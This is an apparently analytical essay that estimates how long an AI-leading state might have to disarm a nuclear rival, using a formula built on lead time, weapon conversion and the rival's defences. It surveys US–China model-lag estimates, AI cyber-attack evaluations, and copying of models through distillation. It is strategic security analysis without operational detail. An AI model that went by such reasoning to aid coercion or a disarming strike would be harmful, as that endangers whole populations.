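Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then get ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that this danger is manageable. He also reports that the laboratories, to protect trade secrets, have given evaluators less access than they promised. Inspectors from a rival state would presumably see much less.

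In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offered a more hopeful view of the lead. Chinese companies save time and money by closely following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, reuse proven methods, and buy specialised data once it is cheaper. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, the same effect that lengthens the catch-up time in Gan's model. Limits on computing power, or on using AI for AI research, would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it.

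If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could slow down without an agreement, which would make caution easier for Washington but would not reassure Beijing. Holding models back would leave the real gap just as wide but harder for China to see, because only the companies that built the strongest American systems would be using them.

### Telling caution from coercion

A cautious leader and a coercive one would do many of the same things. Both would guard their models and restrict their rival's access to chips. Both would also invest in safety research, since even a coercive leader would need an AI it could control. A follower could watch for years and still not know which kind of leader it faced.

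The rival would learn more from measures that reduce the leader's own advantage. Sharing safety research is one such measure because, as Kapelko notes, work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. A leader bent on dominance might share a little to placate its rival, but it would have a strong reason to stop before the rival caught up.

An AI leader might hold back without a binding promise, as the United States did with China in 1964. But a rival could not count on that, and the Soviet Union did not rely on American restraint in the 1950s.

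A follower that can still hide its submarines has some protection whatever the leader intends. It could tolerate a long AI lead more easily than a country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent, and it would have less reason to sabotage the leader's AGI or deploy an unsafe one of its own. A leader that wanted time for safety research would therefore benefit from leaving its rival's nuclear forces alone and not building anything that seemed designed to find them.

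## How to estimate the length of the interval

There seems to be no accepted estimate of how long an AI monopolist interval would last. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The closest published quantity is probably the response window in Gan's model, which is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. But it measures how long a paused leader has to respond to cheating, and doesn't show whether anyone could act with impunity.

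The calculation below does not come from any published work, and nobody has tested it. It shows which facts the answer depends on. Count the months from the moment the leader reaches the AI capability it needs, and let

- L be the lead, the time until the follower reaches the same capability;
- c be the leader's conversion time, which it needs to turn the capability into a fielded means of disabling the follower's retaliation;
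- k be the follower's conversion time, which it needs to turn the same capability into restored retaliation;
- d be the delay before the follower notices the danger;
- r be the follower's response time, which it needs to protect or restore its retaliation without matching the leader's AI.

The interval opens at month c. It closes when the follower has caught up and converted its own AI, at month L + k, or when its other defences are ready, at month d + r, whichever comes first. Its length is therefore

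W = max(0, min(L + k, d + r) − c)

The table gives three cases, in months, with k equal to c.

| Case | L | c | d | r | Opens | Would close | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow weapon | 4 | 24 | 6 | 12 | Never | Month 18 | 0 |
| Fast weapon, short lead | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | Month 3 | Month 7 | 4 |
| Fast weapon, long lead | 24 | 3 | 1 | 12 | Month 3 | Month 13 | 10 |

With a slow weapon, the follower finishes its defences six months before the leader is ready to attack. With a fast weapon and a short lead, the follower ends the interval by catching up. If the lead is long instead, the follower ends the interval with its defences, which are ready 14 months before its own AI could help.

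When k equals c, the follower does everything the leader did, L months later. The formula then reduces to the smaller of L and d + r − c, or to zero if d + r − c is negative. This partly answers Qian's question. With a conversion time of three months and defences ready in month 13, any lead beyond ten months adds nothing to the interval. If c is longer than d + r, there is no interval, however long the lead.

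### What each view assumes

Tan's near-infinite interval requires the leader to destroy or take over the follower's AI projects within W, along with any laboratories, factories and forces that could restore its retaliation. Then neither L + k nor d + r is ever reached. With a fast weapon and a short lead, the leader would have four months to do this to a country the size of China or Russia before the interval closed.

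Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Fearon dispute the value of c. If no AI can find enough of the submarines and launchers, c is infinite and the interval never opens. The interval also never opens under a weaker version of their argument, in which the leader might eventually find a way to locate them, but tunnels, decoys and extra patrols would be ready first, so c would be longer than d + r.

Sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine it, adds to c. With a fast weapon and a short lead, sabotage would have to delay the leader by only four months to prevent the interval, provided the leader did not delay the follower in return. With a long lead, the delay would have to be ten months. Mowshowitz and Delaney discuss delays of this size, so the case for sabotage is much stronger against a short lead than a long one.

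### How large the lead is now

L should be the lead in reaching AI that could disarm a nuclear power. Nobody has built such an AI, so the available figures describe today's models. Many of these figures compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones mostly American, so the lag between open and closed models is a rough substitute for the lag between China and the United States.

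Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this comparison with an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* reports a separate index for cyber skills. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including cyber and mathematics (CAISI 2026). ChinaTalk compares the United States and China directly.

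| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open models and the closed frontier, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open model and the closed frontier in October 2026, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | 8 |
| ChinaTalk, citing Epoch | Released Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 |
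| ChinaTalk's own estimate | The same, allowing for unreleased American models | 9 |

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives an estimate of six and a half months and quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying six to nine. McCaul's estimate of three to five months is at the low end, and Amodei's range of six to twelve months extends higher than the others.

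The choice of test explains some of the spread. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are better evidence for L.

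Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, shows how far a popular ranking can mislead. It did so well in a comparison of web programming that Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. The testers also gave it 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. These results were preliminary and came from only a few tests, but breaking into computers is much closer than web programming to what the side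 in the lead would need.

Even within cyber, the lag depends on the task. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short exercises that each test one skill, and nearly seven months behind on long attacks with many steps. An attack on a nuclear command network would be long, so the larger figure is more relevant. However, UK AISI treats that figure as weaker evidence because it used fewer long tests.

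The lag of any single model is also uncertain. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten five months before. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which extends from below GPT-5's score from August 2025 to above that of GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. The errors for different models probably go in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, but a difference of one or two months between published figures still means little.

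Public models may also misrepresent what each country has. ChinaTalk adds its two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A secret Chinese government project would bias the figures the other way, since no outside tester could include it. UK AISI thinks its methods slightly understated what the open models could do. On balance, these points suggest that four months is too low for general ability and that seven to nine months is a better guess.

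All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. L is how long the follower will need to get where the leader is now, so it is a forecast. The blogger scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the jumps, but UK AISI warned that this did not predict when an open model would match the jumps.

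L could also be longer for an AI that the leader kept secret, because the follower would have nothing to copy. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American lead would be about 13 months without copying. It bases this on past progress and on the leading American laboratories having about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. It estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half of those months by training on the outputs of American models.

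The 13-month estimate depends on the count of chips. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal gives the United States about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 and China 15 per cent, a ratio of only five to one. If each doubling of computing power adds the same number of months to the lead, 16 times the power is four doublings of 3.25 months each, and five times the power would give a lead of about seven and a half months. The two ratios measure different things at different dates, and the one for the leading laboratories is probably more relevant here.

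### Whether the lead grows by itself

Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect a small lead to grow by itself once AI speeds up AI research. The measured lags don't show this so far. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months to four. UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months, for models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months. Epoch's cyber index then gave 6–7 months in October 2026. The methods and models changed between these measurements, so they can't settle the question, but a quickly compounding lead should have shown up in more than one of them.

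A late-November forecast in Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. It attributes this to the United States making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and to American companies making their models harder to copy. A lead that widened for these reasons would stop widening once the measures took full effect, or shrink if China found ways around them.

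Copying works against the compounding of the leader's advantage. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from one Chinese company, MiniMax, and focused on AI agents that write software. ChinaTalk points out that AI research is mostly software work. A follower that copies the leader's programming ability therefore copies part of what would speed up the leader's research.

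It is too early to rule out compounding, because the argument for it mainly concerns a time when AI does most of the research. In Cotra's version, the lead would not even have to lengthen, since the same few months would contain far more progress. Gan's model can be used to quantify this. It covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field, and the leader makes half of that progress in the last three months. At the start, a follower six months behind trails by 6 per cent of the total progress. If it repeated the leader's path exactly, with the same six-month delay, it would trail by 71 per cent when the leader finished. L would be six months throughout, but the gap in ability would have grown twelvefold.

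A wider gap in ability would therefore mostly affect c and r in the formula. The leader could design its weapons sooner, and the follower's defences might fail against attacks that its own AI could not anticipate. However, Gan chose his inputs for illustration, and his model does not include weapons.

Segal thinks self-improving AI could leave smaller countries permanently behind if progress still required huge amounts of energy, computing power and money. China is better placed than those countries, but not as well placed as people often assume. Qian examines six common reasons for thinking it will catch up and finds most of them weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the surplus for AI without advanced chips. It trains many of the best researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87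 still did in 2025.

### How long weapons and defences take

Weapons that need new hardware have taken years to build, even when the government gave them high priority and a great deal of money. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and had its first bombs three years later. The Navy began the Polaris programme in 1956, and the first submarine went on patrol in 1960. The Air Force started the Minuteman missile in 1958 and put it into silos in 1962.

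Pimpale's estimate of two to five years for a country with a large AI lead is in the same range. The attack he describes also depends on equipment that is only starting to appear. According to his article in AI Frontiers, the United States will launch the first satellite of a planned radar constellation in 2028. The attack needs a much larger constellation, which he expects AI to make affordable by the mid-2030s. If AI cut a four-year programme to two years, c would still be 24 months, as in the slow-weapon case.

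A conversion time of three months is possible only if the leader can attack with forces it already has. It might use AI to work out from existing intelligence where the launchers are, or to break into the follower's command network. The cyber tests show that this kind of work can be quick. UK AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Kimi K3 completed all of it in one of ten attempts. But the simulated network had about 20 computers, no defenders, and a route to the target that its designers had deliberately left open. An attacker could not count on any of these conditions in a nuclear command network, so c could be much longer than three months even for a cyberattack.

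Response times vary even more. Bombers on alert can take off within minutes, and a navy can send more of its submarines to sea within weeks or months. Building new forces takes years, as it did for the Soviet Union in the 1960s and for China after 2020.

The quick measures matter most, because they can protect a country while it builds the slow ones. In both fast-weapon cases r is 12 months, which assumes that patrols and dispersal don't work. If sending submarines to sea restored the follower's deterrent within a month of the warning, d + r would be at most two months. The leader needs three months to prepare its attack, so the interval would never open, however large its lead.

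The follower's conversion time can be much longer than the leader's, contrary to the table's assumption. After its first test, the Soviet Union took most of a decade to get a force that might survive an American attack and destroy a city in reply. China took about sixteen years after its own first test to get a missile that could reach the United States. If k in the fast-weapon, short-lead case were nine months instead of three, the interval would last ten months instead of four. A follower that already has an arsenal is better placed than those two were, since it only has to protect what it has.

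### What shortens the interval

The next table changes one thing at a time in the two fast-weapon cases. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | W with a short lead | W with a long lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 |
| The follower steals the finished AI after one month | 1 | 1 |
| Someone publishes an equally good AI after two months | 2 | 2 |
| Copying from the leader's models halves the lead | 2 | 10 |
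| The leader loses three months of its lead by pausing development | 1 | 10 |
| The leader waits three months before fielding its weapon | 1 | 7 |
| The follower's defences are ready six months sooner | 4 | 4 |

Theft removes the whole lead at once, however large it is. But with one sixteenth of the leader's computing power, the follower could run far fewer copies of the same AI, and its own conversion might take longer than three months.

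Copying a model from its outputs is slower. In this method, called distillation, a developer asks one model many questions and trains another on the answers. Toner (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, describes three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts to do this to Anthropic's models. A developer can target particular skills through the questions it asks (CNAS 2026). A follower that feared a disarming strike could therefore concentrate on the skills it needed for defence, and its lag in those skills might be shorter than its general lag. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Chinese institutions already use distilled models, or propose to, in surveillance and in military and cyber operations.

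American companies are trying to stop this. ChinaTalk reports that, on early evidence, Anthropic's latest measures have cut the data copiers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers' attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. These measures may not keep working, and they don't hide everything. When an AI agent edits files or runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can record each action and use the records to train a rival model.

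Writers disagree about how much of China's progress depends on copying. Chan told a House committee in written testimony that distillation does not fully explain China's progress and can improve a model only so far. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following closely is a little larger than the Institute for Progress's figure of six and a half months, because Chinese companies also buy training data later and more cheaply. In Gan's main case, halving the rate of copying would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity would lengthen it only to 13.3 months.

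Anthropic makes a similar assumption in two scenarios for 2028. The United States and its allies have a commanding lead if they tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation, and China is close behind if they don't. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, but L surely does depend partly on policy.

A leader that wanted an interval would have little reason to release its model openly, but a competitor that cared more about customers than strategy might publish an equally good one. UK AISI stresses that nobody can undo an open release, because people keep copies and can remove the safeguards. Followers can also learn from a partial release, and sometimes just from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within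 seven months, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

If the follower learns mainly by copying, a pause in AI development shortens the leader's interval by less than the length of the pause. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full pace when the two have the same ability and date, so the leader could slow down a long way and stay ahead. But a leader that put only 0.5 per cent of its computing power into improving its AI and 25 per cent into safety would lose the lead after about 20 months. A delay in fielding the weapon, by contrast, shortens the interval by a month for every month of delay, even with a very long lead.

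In the short-lead case, the follower catches up in month seven, so early countermeasures help only if they are ready before then. With a long lead, they are the follower's best hope apart from theft. The follower can also start them before the leader reaches the necessary capability, which makes d negative. If it started 10 months early and needed 12 months, it would be ready in month two, a month before the leader could attack.

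Pimpale accepts in AI Frontiers that building more silos, submarines and launchers would protect a follower in the short term, and so increase c, because the leader would have to enlarge its own forces until it was sure of destroying them all. He expects the leader to win this arms race eventually if its AI makes its weapons cheap enough. But a follower that gained two years by building more would be well past month 13 by then, and might have caught up.

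### Where the calculation can go wrong

The most serious weakness is the assumption that a follower can retaliate again once its AI equals the leader's. AI that helps the follower find the leader's submarines doesn't hide the follower's own. If both sides could find and sink the other's submarines, each might be able to disarm the other by striking first, and neither could rely on striking back. Both would then have an open interval, and the leader's would not have ended when the follower caught up. If L + k therefore drops out of the formula, the interval in the fast-weapon, short-lead case grows from four months to ten.

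The formula also assumes that the follower stays intact until it recovers. A leader that used the interval to attack could destroy the laboratories and factories that the follower needed, which would make both k and r longer or endless. W is therefore the time available to a leader that hasn't yet acted, not the time the follower would remain helpless after an attack.

The inputs affect one another. Secrecy would lengthen d, but it would also rule out the satellites and interceptors that the leader might need. A much larger lead in ability might both shorten c and lengthen r, which would extend the interval more than either change alone, but it might also frighten the follower into acting sooner.

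Some of the judgement lies in choosing c, because a government willing to lose a few cities would be ready to attack sooner than one unwilling to lose any. In practice, third countries can also prevent the interval from opening.

Putting an average into the formula is also unsafe. Suppose the lead is 24 months, the follower's defences are ready in month 13, and c is equally likely to be three months or 24. The average of c is 13.5, which gives an interval of zero. But half the time the interval would last ten months, so the average interval is five. Someone who used only the best guess for each input could conclude there was no danger when there was an even chance of a long interval.

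### The input that matters most

The length of the interval depends most on the leader's conversion time. In this table, the follower's defences are ready in month 13 and k equals c.

| Conversion time | L = 4 | L = 7 | L = 9 | L = 13 | L = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
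| 13 months or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once c reaches nine months, it makes no difference whether the lead is four months or two years. Published estimates of the lead are also fairly close together, ranging from three to 13 months, while c could be from a few months for a software attack to five years for Pimpale's full programme, or may have no finite value.

The follower's response matters almost as much, because c counts only in comparison with d + r. If the follower needed three years to protect its forces, even a leader that took two years to prepare would have an interval in which to act. If the lead were eight months and the follower noticed at once, that interval would last eight months. However, the follower partly controls its own response, and it knows more about its submarines than the leader does.

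Public debate focuses on L, perhaps because people can measure it. If a government learned that its lead was 12 months instead of six, its estimate of the interval would rise by six months at most, and often by nothing. A government with an eight-month lead might face a rival whose defences would not be ready until month 13. If that government learned that it could convert its AI in three months instead of 24, its estimate would rise from zero to eight months.
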